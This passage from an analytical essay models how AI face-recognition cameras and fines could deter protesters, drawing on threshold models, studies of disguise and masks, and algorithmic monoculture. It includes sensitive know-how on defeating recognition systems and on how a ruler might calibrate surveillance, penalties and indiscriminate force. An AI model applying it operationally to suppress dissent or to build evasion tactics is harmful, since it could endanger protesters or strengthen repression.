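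The condition also treats a 5% chance of losing €1,620 as equal to a certain loss of €81. Many people would fear the 5% chance more, because they don't have €1,620. But criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, so doubling the fine probably deters less than doubling the chance of it. Nobody in the crowd knows the real chance of a fine, which the evaluator can measure, so people act on what they have heard. A sensible evaluator would therefore survey residents about how likely they think a fine is and what risk would keep them away, and would treat 3.1% as a rough starting point.

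Wrong fines matter less for deterrence than one might think. Let $q$ be the chance that somebody who stays at home gets a fine anyway. Staying at home saves her only the difference between the two risks, so the condition becomes

$$(p - q) \times F > V$$

With $p$ at 5%, deterrence fails once $q$ passes about 1.9%, or roughly 19,000 wrong fines for one gathering in a city of a million people. The city's limit of 1% wrong fines protects innocent people and perhaps the city's reputation. A ruler who cared about neither could lower the match threshold to catch more masked protesters, accepting many more wrong names.

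### How a small drop in risk can bring out a large crowd

The risk to each person depends on how many others come, as it did in Georgia, but the analysis so far has treated each person as deciding alone. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) worked out the consequences of this dependence in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He defined a person's threshold as the share of the group who must join a riot before that person does. One reason people have thresholds is that the probability of arrest falls as the riot grows.

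His best-known example has 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one needs to see a single rioter, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 join. If the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. A newspaper would describe a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds differ by one person.

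The effect also occurs when thresholds are less evenly spaced. Granovetter also gave the 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. By the same method, a slight fall in risk could cause a similar jump. With a standard deviation of 12, lowering the average threshold from 25 to 24 raises the number of rioters from about four to all 100.

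An authority with limited staff creates such thresholds by itself. Suppose its software can name everyone, but its office can process only $C$ cases. In a crowd of $N$ people, the chance of a fine is then $C/N$, and a person goes when

$$N > \frac{F \times C}{V}$$

With 2,000 cases and a fine of €1,620, someone who values the march at €50 goes if she expects more than 64,800 people to attend, while someone who values it at €500 goes if she expects more than 6,480. A protest in the same city could therefore be small or enormous with identical cameras, fines and opinions, depending on how many others people expect to attend.

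The economist Kuran (1989) adds in *Sparks and prairie fires* that the authority may not see the large protest coming. In his model, people who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, because speaking out would harm them more than keeping quiet. A government can then look secure until a minor event makes the opposition seem slightly larger, and the government's support may then collapse. Kuran's main case is Iran. In a September 1977 study, 16 months before the monarchy fell, the CIA judged the country stable and the Shah's position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would fall.

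These are models, and Granovetter used riots as an illustration without testing his model on any. His outcomes also depend so heavily on one person partly because he assumed that everyone follows their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated person a small chance of acting against their threshold. Removing one person then mattered much less, because someone else usually acted in their place by chance. Crowds with too few people willing to go first also sometimes started anyway. If that holds for real crowds, arresting the likely organisers protects an authority less than Granovetter's model implies.

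Evaluators should set the requirement well above the calculated minimum, because a system that deters people at 5% may fail badly at 4.5%, and attendance in quiet months gives little warning of this. They should also base it on the largest crowd that might plausibly come, because the risk to each person is lowest in a crowd that size.

### Why stopping people on the spot is harder

A large fine can deter people even when they are unlikely to have to pay it, but nothing similar helps a machine that has to keep people out. If 1,000 people try to enter a square and the machines miss 5% of them, 50 get in.

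| What the authority wants | People involved | Largest share the system can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fine of €1,620 that deters people who value going at €50 | Any number the office can process | 96.9% |
| Fewer than 500 people in the square | 1,000 | Just under 50% |
| Fewer than 500 people in the square | 10,000 | Just under 5% |
| Nobody inside a guarded building, with 95% certainty | 1,000 | 0.005% |

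The allowed miss rate shrinks as the crowd grows because the crowd succeeds once a fixed number of people get through, which for a guarded building is one person.

Repeated attempts widen the gap between the tasks, because one success is enough for a protester trying to get past the machines and for an authority trying to fine her. Someone the machines turn away can walk round the block and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, she has a 51% chance of getting in at least once in 14 attempts ($1 - 0.95^{14}$). By the same calculation, a protester who faces a 5% chance of identification at each gathering has a 51% chance of at least one fine after 14 gatherings.

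An authority can lower the robustness required of machines on the street by adding a second line of them. If each line misses 5% of people and the misses are independent, only two or three people in 1,000 will get past both. But if both lines run the same software, a trick that worked at the first will probably work at the second.

It can also try to deter people from approaching, as police do. Few police lines could stop 95% of a determined crowd one by one. They work mostly because people don't want to be among those who get hurt or arrested. A fair test would compare the machines with officers facing the same crowd in the same square, rather than require perfection.

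### How well people see through disguises

The natural comparison for a face camera is a police officer with a photograph. Noyes and Jenkins (2019) tested a similar task in *Deliberate disguise in face identification*. They asked 26 volunteers to make themselves look unlike their own work photograph, with £50 for the best disguise. The volunteers could change their hair, beard or make-up, but couldn't wear hats, scarves or masks. Groups of 30 viewers then judged whether two photographs showed the same person.

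| Viewers | Accuracy lost when the person tried to look different |
|---|---|
| Strangers who did not expect disguises | 35 percentage points |
| Strangers who knew about the disguises | 28 points |
| Friends and colleagues | 11 points |

Telling strangers about the disguises made no statistically significant difference. Knowing the face helped far more, although even friends and colleagues recognised only 87% of the disguised people. Trying to look like someone else was much less effective than trying not to look like oneself, because far fewer changes to a person's appearance will make them resemble a particular stranger. Adversarial patches used against software showed the same pattern.

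Noyes, Parde and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing through disguise*, ran the same photographs through a neural network from 2016. It judged every undisguised pair correctly and rejected every impersonator, but matched only half of the people who were trying to look different. The researchers describe this as chance performance, which slightly understates the network's accuracy, because random guessing would also have accepted half of the impersonators.

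To imitate getting to know someone, the team trained the network to tell the people apart using about 20 ordinary photographs of each. The network improved, matching 72% of the disguised people. Familiarity is the human advantage that a state could most easily copy. An officer might know a few hundred local faces well, but a city whose cameras film bare-faced residents every day could collect 20 pictures of nearly everyone.

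A 2016 network is now outdated, and the field was already moving fast at the time. Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues (2024) report in *Face masks and fake masks* that accuracy on one face test rose from 68% for a 2015 algorithm to 96% for one from 2017. In their own study, they showed people pairs of photographs with a mask on one of the faces. They tested 175 people of typical ability and 136 "super-recognisers", who score exceptionally well on face tests.

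Accuracy averaged 89% on bare faces, 83% on faces with masks drawn on by software, and 81% on faces with real masks. Super-recognisers got 54 of 60 pairs right, and typical viewers got 48. The four algorithms in the study also did worse on real masks than on drawn ones. NIST's mask tests used drawn masks, so the best algorithms probably do somewhat worse on real masks than they did in those tests.

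In *The effect of face masks and sunglasses on identity and expression recognition*, Noyes, Davis and colleagues (2021) also found that covering the face hindered super-recognisers, though they still beat everyone else. An authority could staff its control room with super-recognisers, but they are rare. Fewer than one person in twenty gets full marks on even the easiest of the three tests that Ritchie and colleagues used to select them.

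Practice seems to do little to help people identify faces. Bennetts, Johnson Humphrey and colleagues (*Face masks versus sunglasses*, 2022) tested 135 people at three points between June 2020 and July 2021, while much of the world was wearing masks, and found only limited effects of time. Noyes and Jenkins cite a study in which passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no better than students did, regardless of how long they had been in the job. Software developers, by contrast, cut the median failure rate on masked faces by about a quarter within months.

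People also fall for decoys. Witnesses who see a balaclava know that they haven't seen the face, but they can mistake a very realistic silicone mask for a real face. *More human than human*, a study of such masks, notes dozens of criminal cases in which somebody wore one, and in some of them investigators looked for a suspect of the wrong race as a result.

### What an officer can do that a camera can't

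The viewers in these experiments could only look, so the experiments leave out most of what makes an officer hard to evade. An officer who is unsure can ask a masked man to uncover his face, check his papers, view him from the other side or follow him home. None of this requires better eyesight. Similarly, a sentry who heard giggling from a cardboard box would obviously have investigated.

Improvising takes time, though. To deter our protester, police would have to penalise 3.1% of a crowd of 5,000, or about 155 people. If each arrest occupies two officers for the evening, that takes 310 officers, while the software only has to send 155 fines. Officers would also struggle to identify a stranger among a million residents, which the software does routinely, so they arrest people first and find out who they are afterwards.

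So officers are better suited to places where a few people matter a great deal, such as the door of a guarded building, while machines are better suited to imposing a modest risk on thousands. A robot with arms, or an AI model that can ask questions, could do some of the officers' improvising. The evaluator should test officers and machines against the same volunteers using the same tricks, and let the officers act as well as look.

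### When one trick defeats every copy

Suppose a new trick has a 30% chance of fooling any one officer and the same 30% chance of fooling the city's software. If 100 officers each judge for themselves, about 30 fall for it. If 100 cameras run the same program, and the trick works equally well at each, either all of them fail or none does. The averages are equal, but a crowd can exploit the cameras much more effectively. After trying ten unrelated tricks, it has a

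$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

chance of finding at least one that beats every camera, and then everybody can use that one. Against the officers, the best of the ten tricks would still fail much of the time.

Researchers call the use of one model by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's earlier concern that when institutions share a model, its errors become perfectly correlated. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that if, for example, every employer uses the same faulty model, applying elsewhere protects rejected applicants much less than one would expect. In a city full of identical cameras, correlated errors help the protester, and spare cameras offer much less protection than the earlier calculation suggested, because it assumed independent failures.

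Different products can share weaknesses, so the obvious remedy of buying from several vendors may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, and linked this overlap to a shared developer, architecture and size. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and that an input designed to fool one model fools others to the extent that they share structure. Much of this evidence concerns language models.

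Make-up designed to fool one face-recognition network also fooled another, but altered photographs often failed against networks their designers hadn't targeted.

Variety can also reduce accuracy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions some of the usual objections to relying on one algorithm, and finds that a mixture gives better information if its members are about as good as the single algorithm they replace. A city that added a much weaker second product might therefore lose accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* tries to avoid this problem by training several accurate models on one dataset so that they rarely fail together.

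*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect and which cases one tests. Two programs may both fail in thick fog simply because the images are poor. To measure shared failure, the evaluator should use footage that both programs normally handle well and check whether a trick that beats one also beats the other.

Identical copies have one large advantage for the authority, which is that once the vendor has fixed one camera, an update can fix them all overnight. Telling 10,000 officers about a new disguise may achieve little, since the viewers who knew about the disguises did no better. With shared software, there are therefore long periods when a given trick works on every camera or on none.

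Officers can fail together too, but usually for a different reason. They may all refuse the same order, as the Serbian police did.

### The argument from evasion, premise by premise

Some people might conclude from this that rulers will still need human enforcers, and that this need will continue to limit their power.

1. A ruler whom most people oppose needs enforcement that works on people who are trying to defeat it.
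2. A large population will keep finding ways to make AI enforcers fail, and will share them faster than the ruler can repair the system.
3. Those failures will be large enough to defeat the ruler's purpose.
4. Human enforcers would succeed where the machines fail.
5. The ruler has no other way to make up for the failures.
6. The ruler therefore still needs many human enforcers, who can refuse.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is well supported for systems that nobody has tested against an adaptive opponent. Its claim about how fast resisters share successful methods is less well supported, and that speed depends on whether they can find out what worked.

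The argument most often fails at the third premise. That premise holds for machines that must keep people out, but not for large fines on small crowds, where the authority can miss 95% of masked people and still deter the typical protester. It does hold for fines when donors pay them or when the crowd is too large for the office to process. The fourth premise is half right. Officers see through disguises no better than good software does, and perhaps worse, but they can act on a suspicion and don't all share the same blind spot.

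The fifth premise faces three objections.

### Harsher penalties, indiscriminate force and stored footage

A ruler can compensate for poor recognition by punishing more severely. If a prison sentence is as bad as losing €50,000, the chance of punishment needed to deter someone for whom going is worth €50 falls to 0.1%, or five people in a crowd of 5,000. Almost any recognition system, or a handful of informers, could identify that many.

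But severity has limits. Judges may not impose a penalty they regard as outrageous, and severe penalties do little to deter people who have already lost everything. If a ruler punishes standing in a square as harshly as burning down a police station, the sentence gives protesters no reason to avoid the more serious crime. Prison also requires guards, at least for now, whereas a fine can be collected with only a bank's cooperation.

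A machine that fires tear gas or bullets at everybody in a square doesn't need to identify anyone, so masks, make-up and poisoned photographs are useless against it. Resisters would have to jam it, smash it or use decoys. Most of the evidence on evasion concerns identification, so we can learn almost nothing from the experiments with scarves and snoods about whether such a machine would fail.

However, broad punishment can widen resistance, and the deterrence condition shows one way how. Suppose the ruler punishes a whole district, so that attendees face a 5% chance of a penalty and people who stay at home face a 4% chance. Staying at home now lowers a person's risk by only one percentage point, which is worth about €16 at the earlier fine, so someone who values attending at €50 will still go. Anger may also raise that value. If it doubles to €100, the gap between the two risks must reach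 6.2 points to keep that person at home.

This reply is weaker when force is used only against people in the square, because staying at home is then safe. A ruler who is willing to kill could probably clear one square with machines that don't recognise anyone. Whether the killing would bring out a larger crowd the next day depends on the thresholds of people who haven't yet joined, and Kuran's account suggests the ruler won't know them in advance.

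Stored footage lets the authority try to identify people as many times as it likes. Suppose each year's new software identifies 5% of the people whom earlier versions missed. After ten years the authority would have named about 40% of those it missed at first ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). The tries are not fully independent, though, and no software can recover a face that the camera never recorded. Bags over lenses and 5,000 identical ponchos therefore protect people for longer than a pattern that exploits a quirk in one program. People also fear a penalty that may arrive in ten years less than one that arrives next month.

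Even where these objections succeed, people still repair the cameras, make the arrests and judge the appeals, though their numbers can be small. Under heavy attack, the city needed about 22 technicians at work each day to keep 200 cameras running. If one in ten of the 155 people it fined appealed, and each appeal took an hour, two officials could decide them all in a day. These 24 people could refuse to work, and the fines would soon stop if they all did. But a ruler can choose 24 loyal people carefully and pay them well, which is much harder to do with the 310 officers who would otherwise have to make arrests in that one square.
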